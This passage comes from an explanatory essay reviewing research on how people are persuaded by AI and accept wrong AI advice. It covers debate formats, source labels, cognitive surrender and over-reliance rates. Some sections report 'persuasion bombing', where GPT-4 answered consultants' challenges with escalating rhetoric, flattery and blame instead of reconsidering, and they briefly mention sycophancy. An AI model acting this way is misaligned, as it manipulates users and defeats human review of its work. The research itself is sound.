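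A simulated debate helps only if the debaters know something the reader doesn't. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier studies reports that debate doesn't consistently beat answering directly when judges already have the same information as the debaters, and that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for the side they already favour. That is useful if the model's view is right, but a user who sees one persona win can't tell whether it won because of the evidence or the model's leaning.

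### When two sides create false balance

If each advocate in the coin example can report only three flips, the listener hears of three heads and three tails. Even a perfectly rational listener then ends up at 50%, although the full record justifies 94%. This is false balance, a presentation that makes two positions look equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A debate with equal turns and word limits tends to produce it, because a fluent model can usually find three good points for either side.

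Models don't necessarily create false balance unprompted. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models responded to users who were sceptical of established science, and none of them did so. One, a Llama model, asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often as before. But asking for a debate between a climate scientist and a sceptic implies that both should have an equal voice, and the model will normally write it that way.

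A debate can weaken a sound judgment. In Palta and colleagues' experiments with everyday questions, reading arguments on both sides made correct answers seem less plausible. Rahman and colleagues' figures suggest that, among people with mainstream views, debate corrected about 43% of wrong first answers and overturned about 13% of right ones. With 64% of first answers right, this raised overall accuracy. If the same rates applied to a group that started at 76%, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out, and a group that started at 90% would fall to about 82%.

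The rates would probably not stay the same, since the false side of a claim that 90% of people judge correctly is often hard to defend. High initial accuracy also doesn't guarantee a loss. Among Carro and colleagues' AI judges without instilled beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the estimate suggests asking for a debate when a factual question is hard for the user and its answer isn't already well established.

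Moving towards the middle is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has read only the landlord's brief on rent control is probably too confident, and a tenant's reply should reduce that confidence. The two personas can reasonably have equal time on whether protecting current tenants matters more than keeping homes available for newcomers, but they shouldn't have equal weight on whether controls slow rent growth in the homes they cover, because Kholodilin's review of the research found that controls do. A user can separate the value question from the factual one by asking the model which factual claims both personas would have to accept and how many studies support each disputed claim, then checking the studies it names.

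## Why people argue back less with an AI

Readers usually look up the studies behind an argument only after they start to doubt it. In several experiments, people objected less to an opposing view, or were more open to it, when they thought it came from an AI.

Psychologists use the term counterarguing for producing objections to a message, aloud or silently, while receiving it. Suppose a tenant who supports rent control reads in a chat that capping rents would shrink the supply of rental homes. The tenant first judges whether the claim is worth taking seriously, then decides whether to answer it. Answering means finding an objection, such as that the city exempts new buildings, and the search tends to bring other reasons for the cap to mind. The tenant then settles on a view by weighing the claim against those reasons, and would have little to weigh it against without counterarguing.

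The tenant's beliefs about the speaker can affect this process. The tenant takes a speaker more seriously if they seem informed and impartial, and has a reason to reply if the speaker seems open to changing their mind.

### A partner who seems impossible to persuade

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Tomaino and his co-author Jung told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In fact, every reply came from a language model instructed to argue for the opposite of the person's view.

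People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly. They used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more.

Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they argue when that seems possible. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded, so arguing with it seemed like wasted effort. But arguing back also strengthens a person's own view, so people who see no point in arguing with an AI are easier to persuade.

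Three further tests support this explanation. When participants were told that the AI could be persuaded, or had an explicit goal of persuading their partner, they argued more and the AI's persuasive advantage over the supposed human shrank. When participants received a message that they couldn't answer, the AI label no longer made it more persuasive.

Each test has a weakness. An AI that can be talked out of its position may also seem less sure of its facts, which could make it less persuasive even if nobody argued. A goal of persuading turns a chat into a contest. A one-way message prevents people from replying but not from objecting silently, and it also removes everything else a conversation adds. These different weaknesses are unlikely to have all produced the pattern Tomaino predicted, so the explanation is plausible. However, none of the tests directly assigned people to argue or keep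 quiet.

The label could have changed the arguments people read as well as how they responded. The same model wrote the replies under both labels, but it was replying to what each participant said, so someone who objected got a rebuttal, while someone who listened may have got a fuller version of the case.

FBK Magazine, published by an Italian research institute, describes an earlier study in which people who believed their debate opponent was an AI were more inclined to agree with it. The researchers couldn't tell whether that belief made people agree or whether people guessed "AI" after changing their minds. Tomaino's experiments rule out the second explanation because the label was randomly assigned and participants were told who their partner supposedly was before the conversation began.

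People's reluctance to argue with an AI probably doesn't explain most of its persuasive power. Tomaino reports the direction of the effects but not their size. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants didn't know whether their partner was an AI, so the AI's advantage must have come from something else, most likely the density of its claims. A reluctance to argue also can't explain why AI strengthens views that people already hold. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes surveys in which AI-written messages had their strongest effects on people who already supported the policy and so had little to argue against.

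### Is there any point in arguing with a model?

The belief that an AI can't change its position is partly wrong. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) describes experiments in which models changed how much they agreed with a claim when someone argued with them, and the changes grew over several turns. This happened with both subjective topics and misinformation.

A model sometimes responds to a challenge with more forceful arguments. MIT Sloan quotes Steven Randazzo, a visiting researcher at Harvard, on "persuasion bombing", in which a model defends its output with escalating rhetoric until the person checking it is convinced or worn down. He warns companies that employee review does not remove the risk if the model can persuade the reviewer to accept its work.

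The model's reaction doesn't show whether the objection was right in either case. A model may back down from a true claim because it tends to agree with users, or it may defend a false one fluently. When the model is playing a landlord, the user also has nobody to convince. Someone who wants to know whether rent control works still has a reason to object, because they can find out whether the objection has a good answer that they can check.

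### Seeming informed and impartial

People may also listen to an AI because they think it knows more and is impartial. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with about 2,100 people. In each study, everyone read the same message opposing their own position, but the researchers varied who had supposedly written it.

The first two studies used a message about universal healthcare. One compared ChatGPT with another study participant, and the other compared it with an expert on the topic. The table shows average ratings, and higher numbers mean more of each quality.

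| Perceived quality | ChatGPT v. participant | ChatGPT v. expert |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 v. 4.64 | 4.21 v. 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 v. 5.30 | 6.35 v. 5.82 |
| Intent to persuade | 5.17 v. 5.59 | 5.26 v. 6.54 |

Readers expected ChatGPT to know more than a random participant, and they even rated it as more informative than the expert. The largest gap in the table is in how much more the expert seemed to want to persuade them. Tormala told Walsh that people often dismiss what an opponent says because they assume the opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win.

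The other two studies measured the effects of these impressions. In one, 529 people read a message about vaccination. Those who thought it came from Bard, an early Google chatbot, were more receptive to the opposing position, and more willing to share the message and look for more information, than those who thought it came from a social media influencer. In the other, 665 people read a message about gun control labelled as coming from either an AI model or an advocacy group. The AI label again made readers more receptive. Those who saw it also felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side, rating them 40.5 on a feeling thermometer, compared with 36.0 among those who saw the advocacy group label.

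These comparisons favoured the AI because people have good reason to distrust influencers and advocacy groups. The comparison with an expert was a harder test, but that study measured only impressions of the source. People can also feel receptive without changing their minds, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary.

A larger test of attitude change found no evidence that labeling a message as AI-generated made it more persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Messages attributed to a human moved support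 about one point more than those attributed to AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was.

The researchers deliberately chose policies that people seldom discuss, so many participants probably had no firm view to defend and no opposing group to distrust. Seeming impartial may help an AI more on issues such as gun control, where readers are quick to assume that a human author is on the other side.

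### What happens when the AI seems biased

If an AI persuades people partly because it seems neutral, warning them that it is biased should make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on at least one of six questions, such as whether limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 argued for the consensus view over three rounds, with instructions to be persuasive but truthful.

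Before the chat, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version added facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken view, the share who completely reversed their position dropped from 34% to 22%.

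The researchers also used another model to compare the transcripts in pairs and judge which participant argued more. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little evidence that they had become more dismissive. An AI that seems neutral may therefore be more persuasive partly because people see less need to argue with it. However, the warning may also have worked by stirring party loyalty, not just by removing an impression of neutrality.

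The extra arguing did not necessarily improve anyone's judgment. The model was defending the view that most economists hold, so people who resisted it mostly kept a belief that those economists reject. Tormala makes a similar point to Walsh, that receptiveness could be good or bad depending on whether the AI's message is accurate.

### A chatty style and a false answer

Conversational style can also raise trust in an AI, even when people have no chance to argue. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

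People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", their term for the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. But an assistant's apparent ability to read emotions is a poor reason to believe its claim that ginger works better than chemotherapy.

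The cause is less certain than the effect. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar gave a different explanation, that a chatty style creates a sense of social presence, as if somebody were there. Both explanations could easily be true, and an experiment that varies only the style can't separate their effects.

The researchers also compared four conditions: no prompt to check the answer, a small icon warning that it might be wrong, a button people had to click before continuing, and a button they could ignore. The buttons let people see whether evidence supported the answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon alone was not enough and that trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button clicked it.

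That is a fairly high rate for an optional step, but more than half of people still had an unchecked false answer about their health. Those who chose to click may also have been more doubtful to begin with, so comparing them with people who didn't click probably overstates the effect of checking. The required button allows a better comparison because everyone who saw it had to click. Outside an experiment, people choose their own questions, and checking the answers may take much longer than clicking a button.

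### Where the explanations conflict

Tomaino's and Lu's explanations both predict that people will accept more from an AI than from a person in an ordinary chat, but they differ on one-way messages, which people can't reply to. If people give way because arguing with an AI seems pointless, it shouldn't matter whether these messages are labeled as coming from an AI or a person. If they give way because the AI seems informed and impartial, the label should matter. Tomaino's one-way test and the policy messages that Gallegos and colleagues used fit the first prediction. Lu's studies of one-way messages fit the second, though they mainly measured how receptive people felt.

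Liao and Sundar's result is harder to reconcile with either explanation. A chatty AI seems more human, and by Tomaino's reasoning people should argue more with a partner that seems more human, because it seems easier to persuade. If people value AI for its machine-like objectivity, a personal style should make it less convincing. Perhaps people can see a chatbot as both objective like a machine and understanding like a person, in which case a chatty style would make it more credible without making it seem less objective.

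*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with all these accounts. Ballot and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 argue for three rounds with people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others thought their partner was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by about 7 points out of 100 under the AI label and by about 13 under the human labels. Participants rated the supposed AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom, but counterarguing did not clearly differ between the AI and human labels.

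The partner who seemed more neutral was also more persuasive, which still supports the idea that seeming neutral helps a speaker persuade. But that partner was the human, which contradicts the assumption that the AI will usually seem more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially about health. Their method may also explain some of the gap. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the most trusting people in the human group. They also gave the AI a blunter, more human tone than people expect from a chatbot.

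The result on counterarguing conflicts more directly with Tomaino and Jung's, but the two teams measured different things. Ballot and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had looked for flaws and thought of ways they disagreed, while Tomaino and Jung examined what people wrote. People may object silently to an AI as often as to a person but type fewer of those objections. Their reasons for arguing may also depend on the topic, so that they defend a belief about vaccines against anyone but defend a preference for morning exercise only if there is someone to persuade.

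The label mattered more for beliefs about COVID-19 than for the general conspiracy theories that Boissin and colleagues studied. Dual-process theories of persuasion would predict the opposite, because under these theories people weigh arguments more carefully when a topic matters to them and otherwise rely more on cues such as who is speaking. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people who care about a topic may use the source as additional information rather than as a shortcut. Someone who doesn't argue may also still be thinking hard about what the AI has written, so a lack of objections is weak evidence of "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

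A single experiment could test these explanations against one another. A chatbot would argue against rent control to every participant, using the same set of prewritten points. The researchers would randomly describe it as open to persuasion or not, and as independent or trained by a landlords' association. Only half of the participants would be able to reply. If people hold back because arguing seems pointless, describing the chatbot as open to persuasion should reduce its influence only among those who can reply. If they give way because it seems impartial, saying that a landlords' association trained it should reduce its influence in both groups. Writing the same points in a plain and a chatty style would show whether style has a separate effect.

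To test whether arguing back protects people, the researchers would also ask a random half of participants to write two objections before giving their final view. The chatbot should make both true and false points. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether participants had become better at judging arguments or only harder to persuade.

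## How often people accept wrong AI advice, and what changes the rate

To measure how well people judge AI advice, researchers have to offer both good and bad advice, because a person who rejects all of it will never be misled but will also miss the good advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that did this, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials (one person attempting one puzzle).

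### Right and wrong answers from the same chatbot

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the obvious answer is always wrong. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test suits this purpose because people can check an answer with simple arithmetic.

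Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

People given a chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, and getting more wrong advice did not significantly lower their confidence.

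Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain, and say that people surrender when they adopt its answer without properly examining it. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep control of the reasoning. Nave gives using a calculator as an example of offloading in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

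The experiments can't directly measure the difference between surrender and offloading. Shaw and Nave counted a trial as surrender if the person adopted a wrong answer from the chatbot, and as offloading if the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. Someone who checked the chatbot's explanation carefully but made the same mistake would count as having surrendered.

The chatbot also did less harm overall than the 79.8% suggests. It was right about half the time, and averaging the two kinds of puzzle puts people's accuracy with its help at about 51%, slightly better than the 46% they managed alone. More worryingly, their confidence rose by about 12 points, while their accuracy rose by only about 5.

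### Why the published rates differ

Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people adopted the chatbot's incorrect answers "over 80% of the time", and The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* also gives 80%. The paper reports 79.8% for the first experiment and 73.2% for all three experiments pooled with a small extra online sample. Both percentages count only trials in which someone opened the chat and the chatbot was set to be wrong. The pooled figure includes people who had only 30 seconds per puzzle and people who received payment and feedback. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot's answer after opening the chat.

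| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Both published rates exclude puzzles on which people never opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, and they adopted its answer on 79.8% of those. With the unopened puzzles included, they adopted the wrong answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

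Many of those people would have made a mistake anyway. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, and people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate how many right answers the advice destroyed. Having a wrong chatbot available lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If it made no difference when people left the chat closed, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which they opened it:

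14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

People who consulted a wrong chatbot adopted its answer about 80% of the time, but only about 27% of consultations led them to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right. The assumption behind the 27% estimate is plausible, because people in the later experiments who rarely or never used the chat did about as well as people without it. This estimate is also closer to the usual measure of over-reliance, which counts people who give up a correct answer.

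### Time pressure, payment and personality

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to accept wrong advice. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who opened the chat followed wrong answers at about the same rate with the limit as without it. But they had more trouble finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across the three experiments, the share of wrong advice that people corrected fell by about 12 points under time pressure, to 6.2%. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a mistake, which may explain some of the drop.

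Consulting AI under time pressure can still be sensible. People who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the time-limited puzzles it got right, more than double the share that people solved alone, but only 12.1% of those it got wrong.

The third experiment tested a way to make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

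Even so, payment and feedback did not clearly reduce the damage from wrong advice. People who received both solved 64.2% of puzzles alone and 45.5% when the chatbot was set to be wrong, a drop of about 19 points. Without them, the drop was about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. People who think harder get more right answers on their own, so there are more correct answers that wrong advice can change. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it suggests that rejecting wrong advice twice as often does not halve the harm. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made them more selective.

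Some people were much more likely than others to accept wrong answers. In the first experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. The same increase in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was associated with about three-quarters lower odds. In the pooled results, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also less likely to follow wrong advice.

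These are correlations, and the one with trust is especially hard to interpret because participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles. Some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it. Intelligence also helps people solve the puzzles themselves, which makes a wrong answer easier to recognise.

### A model that is almost always wrong

Outside a test, people can often say they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how access to AI affects that choice. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

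The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so language models tend to invent them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI answered "I don't know" or similar 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. Because the live model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, the researchers ran the experiment again with stored wrong answers. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

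The other three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing if they declined to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do in search engines. Each cell below gives the figure without AI, then the figure with AI.

| Experiment | "I don't know" | Correct |
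|---|---|---|
| Second payment-free group, stored answers | 44% → 3% | Not pooled |
| With confidence ratings, unpaid | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| With confidence ratings, paid | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| With payment reminders, unpaid | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| With payment reminders, paid | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically, unpaid | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| AI answer shown automatically, paid | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

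The first row repeats the stored-answer result for comparison. Across the pooled unpaid groups in the three later experiments, access to AI cut accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. The much-quoted fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five. In the one experiment that measured confidence, accuracy fell from 17% to 1%, and average confidence in the unpaid groups rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

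Because the model was nearly always wrong, people who followed its advice and said "I don't know" less often were not responding sensibly to reliable answers. The AI also did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge, since they lost roughly two-thirds of the correct answers they would have given on their own.

It may have been reasonable for people to trust the model. Nobody told them it was nearly always wrong, and chatbots often answer questions about films correctly. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. People still over-relied on the model, because they gave its advice more weight than its real reliability justified. The results can't show how often AI misleads people in general, since the researchers picked the questions to make it fail.

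Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people lower their threshold for answering when they see a fluent reply. A simpler explanation also fits the data: their threshold may have stayed the same while the AI's answer raised their confidence above it. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more than 50% likely to be right, and paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5.

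Paying participants helped a little. Their accuracy improved, and they asked the AI for advice less often (on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders). But based on the figures in the table, paid participants in that experiment would still lose about 36 cents over six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

### Repetition helps when people learn the truth

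Payment gives people a reason to be careful but no information about when the AI is wrong. Jones and colleagues tested feedback separately and found that people learned which model to trust only when they saw the correct answers. Their question-by-question results show that people started with high trust and lost it as they discovered errors.

In the first experiment, participants discussed five questions with GPT-4.5 and saw the correct answer after each one. The researchers made the model argue for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. When the always-wrong model disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. The always-right model's success rate rose from 80% to 95%.

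Even after feedback showed people that a model had answered four questions wrong, it persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question they were unsure about, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance given their uncertainty. Without feedback, the model's record made no difference. It persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

Even without feedback, people had some sense that the always-wrong model was less accurate. They rated how often it was wrong at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the always-right model, but they didn't act on this suspicion when they received more advice.

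People can be more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer after it has given right ones. When people received feedback, a model that had been right four times in a row then persuaded them of a false answer 96% of the time, though this group had only 24 people. In a later experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 55% of the time with a mixed record and 90% with a perfect one. For human advisers, the rate rose only from 45% to 51%, which could have been due to chance. People seem to draw broader conclusions from an AI's past answers than from another person's.

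In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others. They chose the option Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, though they would have chosen some of those wrong answers anyway. Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while human persuaders' influence did not. The paper attributes this decline to people discovering that Claude was unreliable.

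This seems to conflict with the steady trust that Jones and colleagues found without feedback. One possible reason is that Jones and colleagues chose questions so that people were confidently wrong as often as they were confidently right, so disagreement with the adviser gave them little evidence about who was mistaken. In an ordinary quiz, people's most confident answers are more likely to be right, so an adviser's disagreement with those answers is evidence that the adviser is wrong.

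### Persuasive explanations and confident opponents

People who can't check an answer may look for an explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people short tables of facts and asked them to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

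The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy did not change significantly. Accepting one more right prediction and one more wrong prediction has no net effect on accuracy. An analysis that was not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

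The explanations did not improve participants' decisions, even though participants learned the correct answer after every case. People can learn from feedback how often a model is right, but not whether its next prediction is wrong. The explanations helped little with this either, because they mostly discussed facts already in the table. For example, a model can generate an explanation of why a student with little study time probably failed, even if the student passed.

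Explanations are more useful when people can test the reasoning. Jones and colleagues compared full conversations with a bare message claiming which answer was correct. On the last question, where the AI always argued against a correct answer, conversations persuaded 42% of people and bare messages 17%. But on earlier questions without feedback, conversations persuaded people 81% of the time when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. Bare messages persuaded people at least as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Arguing made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, but it also gave people reasoning they could judge.

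Those people had been confident in their original answers, which probably helped them resist. People who started out more confident were harder to persuade in all four experiments. GPT-4.5 persuaded about 84% of people on the questions they were least sure about. On questions where people were right and, on average, 95% confident, it persuaded 42%, although only about 3% would have switched by chance.

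People do discount an AI that contradicts a firm belief, but often not by enough. This was understandable in Jones and colleagues' experiments, because the questions were tricky. Participants got only about half of them right, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were correct, and someone who had just learned that a confident answer was wrong had good reason to doubt the next one. A belief based on direct experience, such as a tenant's knowledge of their own lease, should be harder to change.

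### Professionals who challenge the answer

Expertise should help people notice bad advice, but it may not help much if they check that advice by asking the same model. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues recorded all 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when the consultants questioned the model's suggestions.

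When consultants challenged the model, it often defended its original recommendation more forcefully. It first added statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant kept pressing, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its recommendation. Further challenges brought a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its own credibility and more use of "we". In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had failed to supply the financial data.

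A consultant who asks for the reasons behind a recommendation and receives a page of calculations could easily mistake this for a successful check. But the calculations come from the same system whose answer was in doubt, so the consultant still has no independent evidence that they are right. Comparing the figures with the company's accounts would test them, and the researchers likewise advise employees to check facts outside the chat.

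The study shows how a model can respond to challenges, but Walsh's account of it doesn't show how much those responses raised acceptance. Walsh reports no acceptance rate and no comparison with a model that simply answered the question. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

The consultants knew how to analyse a business, but they had no experience of this company because it didn't exist. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study could examine the tissue themselves, and they gave up correct judgments at a rate of about 7%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that experts are better protected when they can inspect the evidence without going through the AI.

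### How far the rates apply outside the laboratory

None of these experiments measures the share of everyday AI advice that misleads people. That share depends on how often people ask, how often the answer is wrong, and how often they accept wrong answers. The experiments measure acceptance well, but the researchers set the error rate, at about half in Shaw and Nave's puzzles and close to 100% in Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions.

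If a model is wrong on 5% of the questions someone asks it and the person accepts 80% of its wrong answers, they will accept about four wrong answers per 100 questions. That is much less alarming than 80%, but even one wrong answer could matter a great deal if it is about a drug dose. The acceptance rate may be higher in daily life, because a model that is usually right builds up the sort of record that made people so easy to mislead in Jones and colleagues' experiment. But it may also be lower, because people outside a laboratory can search the web or ask a friend, which most of these experiments discouraged or made impractical.

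Feedback is also less common outside the laboratory. Someone who follows an AI's career advice may wait years to see the result, and even then won't know what would have happened otherwise. For a political or historical question, there may never be a clear answer. Everyday use of AI is therefore often closer to the experiments without feedback, in which a model's record of errors did not reduce its influence.

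Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs that users check AI answers in real conversations. They collected 489,283 AI answers, each paired with the user's next message, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT and other well-known chatbots. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted the replies by whether users asked the AI to support its answer, disputed the answer, or did neither.

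Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases and carried on in the other 71.3%. The second figure measures something different from the acceptance rates in Shaw and Nave's experiments, although the numbers are similar. Most of the answers may have been right, in which case carrying on was sensible. Some users may have checked elsewhere before replying, which a chat log can't show. The data also leave out everyone who read an answer and closed the window, whether they were satisfied or had given up on the chatbot.

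The answers gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to an outside authority with words such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Users who wanted evidence often had to ask the chatbot for it, and its own answer is a weak check, as the consultants' experience shows. Checking was also concentrated in certain conversations, so the average combines users who questioned a lot with users who questioned very little.

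Simon is sceptical that persuasive chatbots will have a large influence on the public. Researchers pay participants to talk to a model, whereas a campaign has to get people's attention first. Changing a view that someone already holds is even harder. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform politics on its own.

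His argument is strongest for unsolicited messages. It applies less well to people who ask a chatbot for advice, because the chatbot already has their attention. People also tend to ask about things they haven't made up their minds about, and Jones and colleagues found them easiest to persuade on those topics. The rent-control user went looking for an argument, had no settled view and received no feedback afterwards, so Simon's two obstacles would have done little to protect them.

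AI advice can also reach people who never asked for it. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answer automatically, unpaid participants said "I don't know" 1% of the time and got 7% of the questions right. Search engines that put an AI summary above their results make it much easier for AI advice to get attention, at least from people who came with a question.

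## Questions with no right answer

The experiments on wrong advice all needed questions with right answers, but many questions people ask chatbots have none. Suppose a woman skipped her sister's birthday dinner to finish some work, and her sister has stopped answering her texts. The woman asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. Researchers couldn't plant a wrong answer in the reply, because sensible people who knew every fact would still disagree about how much a birthday dinner matters.

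The answer also depends on things the model has no information about and the woman may not have decided, such as how close she wants to be to her sister. No accuracy score can show whether she relied on the model too much, so researchers look at whether she or the model made the judgment.

### Requests that hand over the judging

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues distinguish four tasks, two about beliefs and two about actions. For each, they contrast an oracle role with a role that leaves the judgment to the user.

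| Task | Oracle role and example | Alternative role and example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
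| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

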